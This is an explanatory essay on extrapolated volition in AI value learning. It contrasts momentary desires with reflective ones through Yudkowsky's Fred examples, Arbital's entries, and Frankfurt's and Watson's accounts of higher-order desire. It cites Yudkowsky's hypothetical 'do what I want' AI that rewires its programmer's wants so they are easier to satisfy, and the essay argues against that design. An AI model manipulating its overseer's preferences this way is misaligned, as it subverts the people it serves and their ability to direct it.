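# Extrapolated volition and momentary desire in AI value learning

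## The question: fulfilling an impulse or following a volition

Extrapolated volition is an idea from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. A person's volition here means what they would choose if they knew more, thought more and had more self-control, which may differ from what they ask for now. Extrapolating a volition means working it out by changing a model of the person's mind in specified ways. The best-known version of the idea comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to say what people should build a very powerful AI to do. A momentary desire is a want that is active now but that the person may soon lose or reject. The two can conflict, and a system meant to give people what they want then has to follow one or the other.

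Suppose a stranger insults a man in public, and for a few seconds part of the man wants the stranger tortured. If an AI system detects this wish, from his words or more directly, and carries it out, it has fulfilled a desire he really had. Whether it has followed his volition depends on details not yet given, and there are at least three ways to fill them in.

In the *passing impulse*, the man notices a moment of cruelty in himself, is a little appalled, and disowns it before he says anything. In the *angry request*, he tells the system to have the stranger tortured and means it at that moment, though by the next morning he would regret asking, and regret it far more if the system had obeyed. In the *settled wish*, he calms down, learns all there is to learn about the stranger and about torture, hears the arguments, thinks for as long as anyone could reasonably ask, and still wants the stranger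 tortured.

If the system obeys, the stranger suffers the same harm in all three versions, but the versions differ in how the wish relates to the rest of the man's mind. A system that acted on the passing impulse would wrong him as well as the stranger, because it would do something in his name that he had already rejected. The angry request is harder, because he did ask. With the settled wish, nobody can defend a refusal by saying that deep down he wants something else, so the grounds for refusing have to come from outside him, most obviously from the harm to the stranger.

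### How a system comes to face the question

Any system that learns from people has to treat some of their wants as evidence and others as noise. Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices, words or ratings, so that an AI system can act on it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the name "value learning problem" from the researcher Nate Soares and splits the problem into two tasks. The first is to identify which values bear on a decision, and the second is to use observed decisions, texts or conversations to estimate how a person ranks those values. Some methods skip the explicit ranking. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a machine learns human-aligned behaviour through imitation and teaching in a cooperative game, without explicitly defining any particular value.

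Some researchers use the term more narrowly, for systems that represent values explicitly. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach and reports that implementations remain scarce. The broad sense is more useful here because it includes the methods developers use to train language models. The main one is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), developers who train this way use preferences in place of values, an idea borrowed from revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that choices show what people want. The paper also describes a widely recognised problem, that these methods treat preferences as static and the same across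 people.

The insulted man's preference reverses overnight, so a method that assumes preferences are static will record one preference or its opposite depending on when someone asks him. Even an explicit instruction, which is about as clear as this kind of evidence gets, may not help, because a man with an angry request and a man with a settled wish could say exactly the same sentence.

### Decision and volition

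Yudkowsky introduces volition with an example that has no anger in it. Fred wants a diamond. There are two boxes, A and B, and exactly one of them contains a diamond. Fred guesses that it is in A and asks for A, but it is in B, and the person he asks knows this. Fred's decision, meaning what he actually chooses or asks for now, is box A. His volition is box B. Yudkowsky thinks that someone who hands over box A, as requested, has not really helped Fred, and he gives four ways of saying why:

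1. Fred would be disappointed on opening box A and happier on opening box B.
2. If Fred gets box A, he will predictably look back and wish he had chosen B. If he gets box B, he will be satisfied with his choice.
3. Fred wanted the box with the diamond in it. He named box A only because he guessed that the diamond was there.
4. If Fred had known which box held the diamond, he would have chosen box B.

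These are different claims, about happiness, regret, the real object of the desire, and a choice under better information. For Fred they all support the same box, which makes the example easy. For the insulted man they lead to different conclusions. He might enjoy the stranger's pain for an hour, so the appeal to happiness is unclear at best. In the angry request he would regret the torture by morning, which counts against obeying. Asking about the real object of his desire helps if he mostly wanted the humiliation to stop and torture was the first remedy that came to mind, but not if he wanted the pain for its own sake. Better information may not change his choice, because he already knows what torture is and who insulted him, and what he lacks is calm. A procedure that only corrected factual mistakes would therefore resolve Fred's case but could leave the angry man's desire unchanged, which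 is one reason Yudkowsky's extrapolation changes more than a person's knowledge.

When the man's wish is settled, the four tests agree again, but this time the torture passes them all: he would be glad of it, would not regret it, wants the thing itself, and chooses it with full information. The tests are meant only to show whether an act helps him, so passing them does not show that anyone ought to perform it.

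Most extrapolation is too ordinary to notice. In Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, someone asks a friend for orange juice. The friend finds only lemonade in the refrigerator and brings that, having imagined what the other person would want on seeing the same shelf. Yudkowsky similarly remarks that the Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the real Fred that people just say "Fred wants box B", without mentioning the imaginary one. Arbital also has a case closer to the insult, in which a person wants revenge on the Capulet family but would be dissuaded by a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Predicting that an argument would change the person's mind requires a much better model of that mind.

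Knowing Fred's volition does not settle how to act on it. Yudkowsky's options include advising Fred to ask for box B, opening both boxes so that he can look, handing him B, quietly moving the diamond into A, and letting him make the mistake so that he learns to choose more carefully. Fred's angry request still carries some weight on Yudkowsky's view. He writes that "the whim of this present moment" counts for something in a person's extrapolated volition, but may be outweighed if the person's future self would predictably be horrified.

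Yudkowsky advises anyone who finds a genie in a bottle to lock the bottle away unless the genie attends to volition as well as decision. Genies in stories usually fail in a slightly different way. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* describes the old tales as being about the gap between the wish as stated and the wish as intended. Tithonus receives immortality without youth, and the sorcerer's apprentice gets his water and a flooded house. A genie that always granted the intended wish would still be dangerous to the insulted man, because he intends exactly what he asks for in anger.

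### One person and many

Yudkowsky's larger proposal is *coherent* extrapolated volition, in which the AI would extrapolate the volitions of all living humans and act on what they agree about. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, suggests that nearly everyone's extrapolated volition might oppose an AI turning them into paperclips, while people would still disagree about the best pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the paperclips and leave the pizza alone. The strength and clarity of preferences count as well as the number of people who hold them, so Yudkowsky allows a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity to counter a weak and muddled one of 60%. He also expects hatreds between groups to cancel out and goodwill to add up. Combining volitions this way might well protect the stranger even from the insulted man's settled wish, because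 the stranger's own extrapolated volition would presumably object, as would a great many others. But the combining step takes each person's volition as an input, so what the insulted man himself wants must be determined first.

### Unconscious, brief, disowned

The 1956 film *Forbidden Planet* depicts a machine that grants wishes without distinguishing conscious wishes from subconscious ones. The machine, a cube twenty miles on a side, turns thought directly into matter. It was built by the Krell, an extinct people who believed they had outgrown their baser selves. In dialogue quoted by Harris (2001) in *The Return of the Krell Machine*, the starship captain realizes that they forgot "their own subconscious hate and lust for destruction". The machine gave these impulses physical form, and the Krell were wiped out in a single night. In *Forbidden Planet*, an Open Forum essay for the film's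 seventieth anniversary, Cameron Shackell writes that the Krell were destroyed by their machines' success.

It would be easy to conclude that the danger lies in unconscious desires, and that a safe system should listen only to the conscious ones. That runs together three contrasts. A desire can be conscious or unconscious, brief or lasting, and endorsed or disowned, where endorsing a desire means accepting it as one's own and as a guide to action. The Krell's hatreds were unconscious and presumably long-lived. The insulted man's passing impulse is brief, and he is fully aware of it. Yudkowsky supplies another case: Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder a man called Steve, and consciously holds that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky does not count killing Steve as helping Fred. (He adds that he would refuse in any case, on his own ethics, and that he is asking only about the help.)

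The table sets these beside some everyday desires in which the three contrasts do not line up.

| Desire | Conscious? | How long? | Endorsed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flash of cruelty after an insult, noticed and rejected | Yes | Seconds | No |
| Fred's repressed wish to murder Steve | No | Lasting | No |
| A woman's twenty-year grudge against her brother, which she wishes she could drop | Yes | Lasting | No |
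| A sudden urge to pull a stranger's child back from the kerb | Yes | Seconds | Yes |
| An emigrant's wish to move home, which he recognises only when his sister points it out | No, at first | Lasting | Yes, once he sees it |

Each contrast suggests a filter that a designer might build into a system. A rule of ignoring unconscious desires would have saved the Krell and would save Steve. But it would not help the stranger, and it would discard the emigrant's wish, which he would be glad to have someone notice. Yudkowsky also accepts that some hidden parts of a person should be considered, because he thinks he may have good in him that he has not noticed and would recognise as his own once someone pointed it out.

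A waiting period is more promising. If the system delayed every violent request by a day, the passing impulse would be gone and the man would have withdrawn his angry request. But the grudge would pass this filter every day for twenty years. The woman who holds it also has a second-order desire (a desire about her own desires) that opposes it, which a waiting period cannot detect. A delay would also be too long for the child at the kerb, who needs someone to act on an impulse within about a second.

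Endorsement sorts the cases in the table best. It rejects the cruelty, the murder and the grudge, and keeps the urge to save the child and the wish to go home. It has trouble with the angry request, which is not in the table, because the man endorses the request while he is angry. He would say then that the stranger deserves it and that he has never been more serious, but by morning he would say the opposite. Asking whether he endorses the wish is therefore of little use until someone specifies whether to ask him as he is in the street, as he is the next day, or as he would be after a year of thought and with much more knowledge than he has at either time.

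## How extrapolation changes a desire, step by step

In Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, a volition is what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". The wish must also be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". This list is an idealisation procedure, meaning a set of changes that turns an actual person into the version whose wishes count. Yudkowsky wrote it for the whole of humanity, but each phrase also makes sense for one person, and he explains several of them with stories about Fred.

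The procedure starts from a model of the person's mind, together with anything relevant that the AI knows and the person doesn't, such as where the diamond is. When a reader asked how to extrapolate from that, Yudkowsky described an imaginary series of upgrades in which the person gains new knowledge, sits and thinks for a year, and then grows up for another fifty years before giving their opinion. The AI predicts how these upgrades would turn out, in as much detail as the prediction needs, without changing the real person. The result is an estimate of what the upgraded person would choose. Yudkowsky warns that calling a procedure "extrapolation" does not make it one. For example, he thinks Fred would object to a program that swapped him for a potted plant and read the movement of the leaves as his volition.

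### Knowing more and thinking faster

"Knew more" changes only a person's beliefs. When the AI replaces Fred's false belief about the diamond with the truth, the extrapolated Fred asks for box B. Yudkowsky also describes a harder case, in which Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. Correcting this Fred's belief gives no clear answer, because he has more or less forbidden the correction but still expects its benefits.

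New facts could help the insulted man if he misheard, or if the stranger was delirious with fever. Anger often depends on a belief about what the other person meant, and correcting that belief may end the anger. But he may have understood the insult correctly. Learning that he will be horrified by morning might still matter. Fred changes boxes when he learns where the diamond is because he wants the diamond. The insulted man will change his mind when he learns about his future regret only if he cares now how he will feel tomorrow, and a very angry man may not. He may even expect the regret and dismiss it as cowardice.

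If a person "thought faster", he would do more reasoning with the beliefs and wants he already has. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With an extra week of thought, he would see and prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to include thinking smarter, such as with more neurons.

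The banana is still the goal at the end of the week, and only the method has improved. A furious man who thought ten times as fast might likewise devise a better plan for the torture. Thinking can also change goals. He might notice that the punishment is wildly out of proportion, or remember insulting someone himself. The example also combines extra thinking with extra time, which matter separately for anger because most anger fades in a week whether or not anyone thinks. Speeding up the man's reasoning while he stays furious is a different procedure from letting a week pass, and Yudkowsky's description fits either.

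Knowledge and competence have a standard outside the person. *Position* (2026) proposes fixed requirements of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness for AI. It points out that Yudkowsky's procedure already presupposes the first two in the words "if we knew more, thought faster", and that people can check both against the world today. Anyone can open box B, or try the plan with the teddy bear. It is much less clear what anyone could check to find out how angry a man should be when he makes a decision. For that, Yudkowsky relies on the man's own view of what he should be like.

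### Fred and Steve

The condition "were more the people we wished we were" is based on the observation that people are inconsistent when they reflect on themselves. Everyone has parts of themselves they would change if they could. The AI predicts what a person would be like if his wishes about his own character came true, and then what that version of him would choose.

Fred's repressed desire to murder Steve is the easy case, because Fred consciously rejects murder and has never decided to commit one. In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred consciously decides to murder Steve and, when asked why, gives a respectable reason, that Steve hurts other people and somebody has to stop him.

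Yudkowsky proposes that the AI look inside Fred's mind, which humans can't do. The AI finds that Fred believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. Fred also hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, which is part of the worldview of the islands he comes from. The AI extrapolates this hope and predicts that it will deepen over the years, even after Fred realises that such beings are a myth. It also finds that Fred decided to kill Steve because he hates him, and that his talk of protecting others is a rationalisation. Finally, the AI predicts that as the hatred diminishes, Fred would repudiate the killing and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include his decision to kill Steve.

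This verdict depends on facts about Fred, and more facts about Steve would not have produced it. Steve might really hurt people, and learning more about him could then strengthen Fred's case for killing him. Reducing the hatred also tests the reason Fred gave. If he wanted to kill Steve to protect others, he should still want to once he hates Steve less, since the others are in as much danger as before. Telling Fred about his real motive might have been enough, given what he believes about hatred, but he could have answered that Steve needs to be stopped whatever Fred's motives are. That answer is harder to give on behalf of a Fred who has lost the hatred and no longer wants to kill Steve.

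The AI reduces Fred's hatred and not his pity because Fred wants to be someone who doesn't hate, and that want grows stronger as he learns more. Without it, the reduction would be an alteration that someone else had chosen for him. The verdict therefore depends heavily on details Yudkowsky put into the story, and a Fred who thought hatred an excellent reason to kill would need a different argument. Yudkowsky also considers a designer who decides that compassion is good and hatred bad, and extrapolates only the compassion. He points out that this decision would come from a human judgment about which feelings are worth having, and he wants the procedure to use that judgment as it exists in the people whose volitions the AI is extrapolating.

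Yudkowsky uses "human" for what people are and "humane" for what they wish they were. He wants a volition to include both. He also suggests that the case of Fred's hatred seems further from ordinary help than the diamond case mostly because people cannot edit their own feelings. He suspects that if they routinely did, they would treat Fred's predictable regret after losing his hatred much like his regret after finding the wrong box empty.

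### Company, and a say in the procedure

The phrase "had grown up farther together" adds other people to the extrapolation. Real people develop by dealing with each other, so Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. This step starts with the person and the people around him, has them live and argue together for longer, and outputs what he would want after that. Yudkowsky hopes to capture the social forces that make people nicer. He admits that predicting social interaction is probably intractable, but thinks it is no more so than predicting one individual.

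The company people keep can also make them worse. The insulted man might spend the next year with friends who find the insult funny, or with friends who tell him that no self-respecting man would let it go. Yudkowsky's partial answer is that people's extrapolated volition may be to leave out some social influences as not worth extrapolating, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show.

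"Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that a person's volition should take into account only the desires and traits that the person would want it to. For each of Fred's desires, the AI asks whether Fred wants it included in his volition, and leaves it out if he doesn't. Yudkowsky places this step early, before the AI asks what Fred's extrapolated volition calls for.

This condition is almost enough to exclude the passing impulse. The man has already rejected his moment of cruelty, so he would say no if the AI asked whether to include it, and nobody would need to predict what he will be like in fifty years. But an AI that consults only the man as he is in the street will count his angry request, because he still wants it counted. The AI has to apply some of the other changes before it asks him.

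### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can go wrong or become less trustworthy. He calls his measures of these problems ad hoc and expects something more elegant to replace them.

*Spread* is unpredictability. If someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and nothing the AI can compute will narrow that down, his volition about bananas is spread out. Making someone more like the person he wishes he were can increase or reduce spread. A man who hasn't decided what kind of person to be may be unpredictable in hundreds of other decisions that depend on that choice. But someone torn between moving to Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. When an extrapolation could have several outcomes, Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep acceptable options open and let the people concerned choose.

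*Muddle* is self-contradiction. A muddled person wouldn't want the banana if he got it, and would complain indignantly if he didn't. Arbital has a related case in which someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these choices. Muddle therefore limits what an AI can conclude about someone, but help is still possible. A helpful person could offer all three toppings at once and see which one the muddled person picks, work out which he would enjoy most, or just make sure that none is poisonous. The helper could also work out what he would ask for after learning that his preferences are circular.

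*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now, and how firm the steps leading to it are. Yudkowsky marks four points on the scale:

- *Ground zero* is the person's actual decision.
- A *short-distance* volition is one he would readily agree with if someone explained it.
- A *medium-distance* volition would take extended education and argument, after which it would seem massively obvious in retrospect.
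- A *long-distance* volition is one his present self finds blankly incomprehensible, as opposed to outrageous or annoying.

Wanting box B is a short distance from Fred's decision, and wanting to spare Steve is a medium distance. The distance depends on the question as well as the person. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. Different possible Freds would write different code, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. But today's Fred already has wishes that rule out some answers. For example, he wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a solar system is.

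The angry request is muddled, since the man will be indignant if the system refuses and horrified if it obeys. The distance to his extrapolated volition is harder to judge. It is more than a short distance, because while he is furious he would not readily agree that he doesn't want the stranger tortured. Yet he will agree at once after a night's sleep, without any extended education. Yudkowsky's scale measures distance from the present self, which can change a good deal in twelve hours without learning anything. Spread is low here only because the story stipulates that the man will regret his request, which a real system would have to predict.

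Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky mentions parents and children as a dangerous exception that society recognises. He applies different precautions to genies. Giving Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous, but grants it once Fred orders it to stop talking back, would not be helping Fred. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing someone that way and shooting him.

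### Stopping and steering

The further an extrapolation goes, the less anyone alive can check it, so an AI that trusted distant volitions completely would be alarming. But an AI that ignored them would do things people will predictably regret. As a compromise, Yudkowsky proposes that distance and spread weaken a volition's power to start an action much faster than its power to stop one.

In his example, the AI predicts with 80% probability that people's unimaginably distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. That is probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but it may not be a good reason to encourage them to fill their lives with cheesecake. If the prediction is wrong, protecting cheesecakes would do less harm in this case than encouraging them, which could reshape everyone's life around the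 error. But the protection would still restrict people today for a reason they can't follow.

Whether a desire is a veto depends on how many possible futures it rules out, not on its wording. Preventing one narrow range of outcomes takes less influence than steering events into such a range. Fred's paperclip objection excludes one terrible future and leaves all the others open, whereas writing the AI's code would commit everyone to something quite specific. The insulted man could phrase his demand as a prohibition ("don't let him get away with it"), but he would still be asking for a particular thing to happen to a particular person. His horror the next morning is a veto, because it rules out the torture and leaves the system free to do almost anything else.

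Yudkowsky states the rule for the combined volition of humanity, where vetoes also need less agreement than positive commands. Applying it to a single man is an extension, though the reasoning carries over well enough. Yudkowsky was also not fully committed to the rule, and later in the same essay he says he has changed his mind about where the rules on influence belong. He came to see them as part of a good world to live in, which the AI's starting procedure should include only if they don't make it too hard to improve the procedure later. He is firmer that a young AI should not guess when spread and muddle are too great. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way.

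The man's decision in the heat of the moment still carries some weight, so the system should override it only if something outweighs it. If the angry man asks for a taxi home, no later version of him will object, and the system should call the taxi. Yudkowsky also expects present decisions to gain weight as people become wiser and their decisions come to match their volitions, until they could vote on things directly. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, summarises his proposal as the view that making AI act on people's current wishes would be a mistake, because people are probably confused, biased, ignorant and self-destructive. This fairly explains why he wanted extrapolation, but it leaves out the weight he gave to what people want now.

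### Arbital's three directions, and the pill

Arbital reduces the conditions for an individual to three directions. The first is more knowledge, both of facts and of how actions would turn out. The second is considering more arguments and judging which are valid. The third, which Arbital calls reflectivity, is knowing oneself better and, to some degree, having more self-control. Arbital presents these as a series of corrections to the naive idea that helping people means giving them whatever they ask for. For example, someone might ask for orange juice without knowing that it is poisonous.

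The wish for revenge on the Capulets belongs under arguments, since the long talk that would remove it need not contain any new facts about the Capulets. Only valid arguments should count. Arbital's example of something that shouldn't is a pattern of rotating spirals that changes someone's mind by hacking the brain. A campaign to outlaw green shoes belongs under self-knowledge. The campaigner sincerely believes he is acting out of the goodness of his heart, but if he could see a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and would drop the campaign. This case is like that of Fred and Steve with lower stakes, except that seeing the bitterness is enough, without anyone having to reduce it.

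Increasing a person's self-control is slightly different from the change in the 2004 essay, which makes him more the person he wishes he were. With more self-control, the insulted man may still be furious but no longer acts on it, whereas after the 2004 change he may not be furious at all. Both versions of him would presumably spare the stranger the torture, but they might disagree about something milder, such as getting the stranger fired. Arbital acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

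Any procedure that consults a changed version of someone has to explain why some changes count and others don't. Arbital gives the example of a pill that would make you think it right to murder children in secret. It would be a mistake to take the pill on the grounds that the murders would then be all right, because changing what you think is right should not change what is right. Arbital compares this to a pill that makes you believe there are seven apples on a table when there are six, which would not change the number of apples.

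Arbital's entry is about the meaning of "right", but its argument also applies to the narrower question of how to help one man. According to the entry, what is right for a person at a given moment is the fixed result of extrapolating the mind he has at that moment. Taking the murder pill makes him want to do something other than what is right. A reader commenting on the page objects that values are always subjective. On this view, if the pill changes a person's values, it also changes what is right, and an AI would be correct to recommend futures with killing in them.

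Yudkowsky gives a practical reason to resist that conclusion in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008). Imagine an AI built on the principle "do what I want". It scores a world where its programmer weakly wants X and has 20 units of it at 20, and a world where the programmer strongly wants Y and has 30 units of it at 60. If X is hard to get and Y is easy, the AI does best by altering the programmer to want Y, which might be iron atoms. Forbidding the AI to change the programmer doesn't work either, because talking to someone changes them, so the AI could no longer talk to him. Yudkowsky compares the flawed AI to a calculator that, when someone enters 2 + 3, computes what it will itself display, so that any answer it displays is correct. An ordinary calculator computes 2 + 3, and can be wrong. For the same reason, he rejects a summary the philosopher Toby Ord offered him, that "I should do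 X" means "I would attempt X if I were fully informed".

The pill argument implies that a system could not make torture the insulted man's volition by keeping him angry, with a drug or with well-chosen remarks about the stranger, until his request looked settled. It does not show that the anger itself is a distortion like the pill, even though the anger changes what he thinks the stranger deserves for an hour or so. Arbital starts the extrapolation from the mind a person has at that moment, and in the street the man is angry. Someone who thought the calm man was the distorted one, too timid to stand up for himself, could use the same argument to discount the calm. The argument gives a reason to hold the starting point fixed, but treating the anger as the distortion requires some further fact about the man, such as his own wish to be less angry.

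### The insult, condition by condition

The table applies Yudkowsky's conditions to an insult, a case he never discusses. A condition "removes" a wish if the wish would no longer count towards what the man wants done.

| Condition | Passing impulse | Angry request |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Removed only if it rests on a mistake, such as mishearing. Short distance. | Removed only if the anger rests on a mistake. Short distance. |
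| Thought faster | Removed if a minute passes, but not clearly by speed alone. Short distance. | Removed if a night passes. With speed alone he may just plan better. Short distance by morning, further while he is angry. |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Removed, since it already appals him. Short distance. | Removed if he wishes that anger had less hold on him. Medium distance, as with Fred. |
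| Had grown up farther together | Probably removed, though there is no need to go so far. Medium distance or more. | Probably removed, depending on the company. Medium distance or more. |
| Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated | Removed, since he would leave it out if asked now. Short distance. | Kept if he answers while angry, removed if he answers the next day. Short distance once he is calm. |

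The passing impulse is easy for this procedure to handle. At the starting point, the man has asked for nothing, and two of the conditions remove the impulse using only what he already thinks of it. A system would get this case wrong mainly by reading the impulse directly and ignoring his reaction to it.

Correcting facts is the least controversial part of extrapolation. Few people would object to a friend who pointed out that the diamond was in the other box. But more facts alone may remove neither wish. The angry request usually goes away only with time or a change in the man's feelings, and a system that makes those changes in its model of him has to justify them in a way that a system reporting a diamond's location does not. The settled wish survives every row by definition, and commenters on *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) disagree about how many people's cruelty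 would also survive.

For the angry man, as for Fred, the justification is that he would rather be less angry. But many people are proud of their tempers. If the insulted man thinks forgiving an insult is weak, making him more like the person he wishes he were could make him angrier, and the system would have to rely on the other conditions to remove his request.

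## Wanting not to want: which desires are a person's own

Yudkowsky's condition that people be "more the people we wished we were" puts a person's wishes about their feelings ahead of the feelings themselves. But both belong to the same person, so ranking one above the other requires an argument. Philosophers have worked on this problem since the early 1970s, mostly because of their interest in free will. They ask what makes a desire a person's own, so that someone who acts on it does what they really want. They usually call accepting a desire as one's own "identification". A person can identify with a desire without approving of it (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2009).

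### Frankfurt's three addicts

The best-known account is Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something or not to do it, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want revenge. Many animals have first-order desires, but he thinks only humans evaluate their own desires.

A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to crave the drug but has no wish to take it, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he couldn't. A man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work is different, because he wants that desire to lead to action. Frankfurt calls this kind of wish a *second-order volition*. (The term is unrelated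 to volition in Yudkowsky's sense.) The insulted man might be like the physician, glad to be furious because he thinks any self-respecting person would be, but not wanting his fury to lead to anything. A system would then be wrong to treat his approval of the anger as approval of torture.

Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. In his view, small children and all nonhuman animals with desires are wantons, and adults sometimes act wantonly. A wanton can be intelligent and reason carefully about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. A furious man who thought ten times as fast and merely planned the torture better would fit this description if he never asked himself whether he wanted to act out of fury.

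Frankfurt illustrates the difference with addicts who all take the same drug. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants to act on the second desire. He fights the craving and always loses. Rostbøll quotes Frankfurt's remark that such a man can say he acts under "a force other than his own". The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he has no preference about which one he acts on. The willing addict is happy with his craving. If a desire to abstain took over, he would do whatever was necessary to regain the craving, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*.

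Frankfurt holds the willing addict morally responsible for taking the drug and the unwilling addict not responsible, although neither can stop. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, defends both verdicts, arguing that the two men differ in how far their actions express their selves. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon separates responsibility from the question of which desires are truly ours. He suggests that a desire might be ours because of its role in our lives or its relation to our other desires, whether or not we adopted it freely. The main question for value learning is which desires are a person's own, since a system deciding what the insulted man wants does not need to decide whether to blame him.

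On the 1971 account, the man does not want to act on the passing impulse. It resembles the unwilling addict's craving, except that the man resists it easily. The angry request is less clear. If he made it without considering whether he wanted to act on his anger, he acted wantonly. If he did consider it and decided that the stranger deserved torture, he was like the willing addict that evening, and nothing in the structure of his desires counts against the request.

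### Desiring without valuing

Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) has two examples very close to the insult. A woman has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Watson thinks neither of them gives the act any value, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

Watson goes further than Yudkowsky, who gives momentary whims some weight. But they disagree less than this suggests, because Yudkowsky was discussing what people ask for and Watson is discussing urges that people reject as they feel them. One can consistently give the angry request a little weight and the rejected urge none.

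Watson allows that an unsatisfied desire can give someone a reason to act, because it may be distressing or distracting. But this is only a reason to get rid of the desire, and a tranquilliser or a cold shower may work as well as satisfying it. If anger is tormenting the insulted man, a helpful system has a reason to relieve the anger but no reason yet to hurt the stranger.

Whether a person values something or only desires it depends on where the want comes from and how it fits with his other aims, not on what he wants. Watson points out that someone may want to eat because he is hungry, because he enjoys eating, or because he wants to stay well nourished. How long the want lasts does not settle the question either. Watson describes a man who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees nothing to be said for acting on them. By his own lights, he loses nothing by abstaining,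 unlike a celibate who thinks sex is good but another life better. The woman with the twenty-year grudge could be estranged from it in the same way as this man is from his inclinations.

Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that they would state, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. He notes that some desires lead a person to sincerely call something worthwhile only while the desire lasts, which he says makes the person's values hard to identify. Under his definition, we would judge the angry request by what the man would say in a cool moment, but Watson offers little argument for giving that moment this authority.

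In a footnote, Watson adds that emotions such as resentment, unlike lust, involve beliefs and some sort of valuation. That seems right about the insulted man, whose anger contains the judgment that the stranger wronged him. The judgment may well be true, and he may still hold it the next day. A system that discarded everything he thought while angry would lose that judgment along with the demand for torture, though he might reasonably still want an apology.

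### Why stop at the second order?

Watson also raised the standard objection to Frankfurt. Second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. A person might be a wanton about his second-order volitions, meaning that he doesn't care which of them prevails. If he needs a third-order desire to settle the matter, he seems to need a fourth to support the third, and so on without end.

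Frankfurt saw the difficulty in 1971. He answered that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so there is no further question to ask. Watson replied that refusing to go any higher is arbitrary. He added that if the decisive commitment makes a desire someone's own, then the higher-order desire does not, and people might just as well commit themselves directly to a course of action.

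Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, traces Frankfurt's later replies. One compares deciding which desire to act on with checking a sum. Someone could always check the sum again, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once the results agree and he has no reason to expect another check to disagree. Likewise, a person can decide which desire to act on once he finds no conflict and expects none. In 1992 Frankfurt added the idea of satisfaction, which means having no tendency to change how one's mind is arranged. Because satisfaction is not itself a desire, it needs no further desire to support it.

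Frankfurt's arithmetic reply handles the case of the insult better than his appeal to satisfaction does. Anger often removes doubt. In the street, the angry man has no doubts and no wish to change his mind, so he may be perfectly satisfied with his request. But anyone who knows him can expect him to reach a different answer if he checks again in the morning, so he has stopped too early. The arithmetic reply therefore relies on what further reflection would produce. Frankfurt needed this only to show that stopping can be reasonable, but applying it to an angry man is already a modest form of extrapolation.

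Watson's own solution is that people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, rather than by inspecting their desires. Their wishes about their desires follow from the answer. A mother who judges that her child's life matters will, for the same reasons, want her urge to drown him to have no effect. The questioning ends because a person can criticise some of his values only by relying on others, so he cannot reject them all at once. Watson admits that a person may still have conflicting values and no way to reconcile them.

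The philosopher David Velleman objected that disowning a desire can be a kind of self-deception. His example, which Peeters recounts, is Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. He acknowledged only the love, and made himself ill by pushing the hatred away. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a desire from consciousness, while a person can refuse to identify with a desire he is fully aware of. This answer fits the insulted man, who notices his cruelty and rejects it, but people may still mistake a flattering picture of themselves for what they want. Peeters describes a student who envies a rival's higher grade and decides to congratulate him, perhaps mainly to avoid looking like a bad loser. If asked which desire was really his, the student would probably name the desire to congratulate his rival.

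### Wholeheartedness and standing policies

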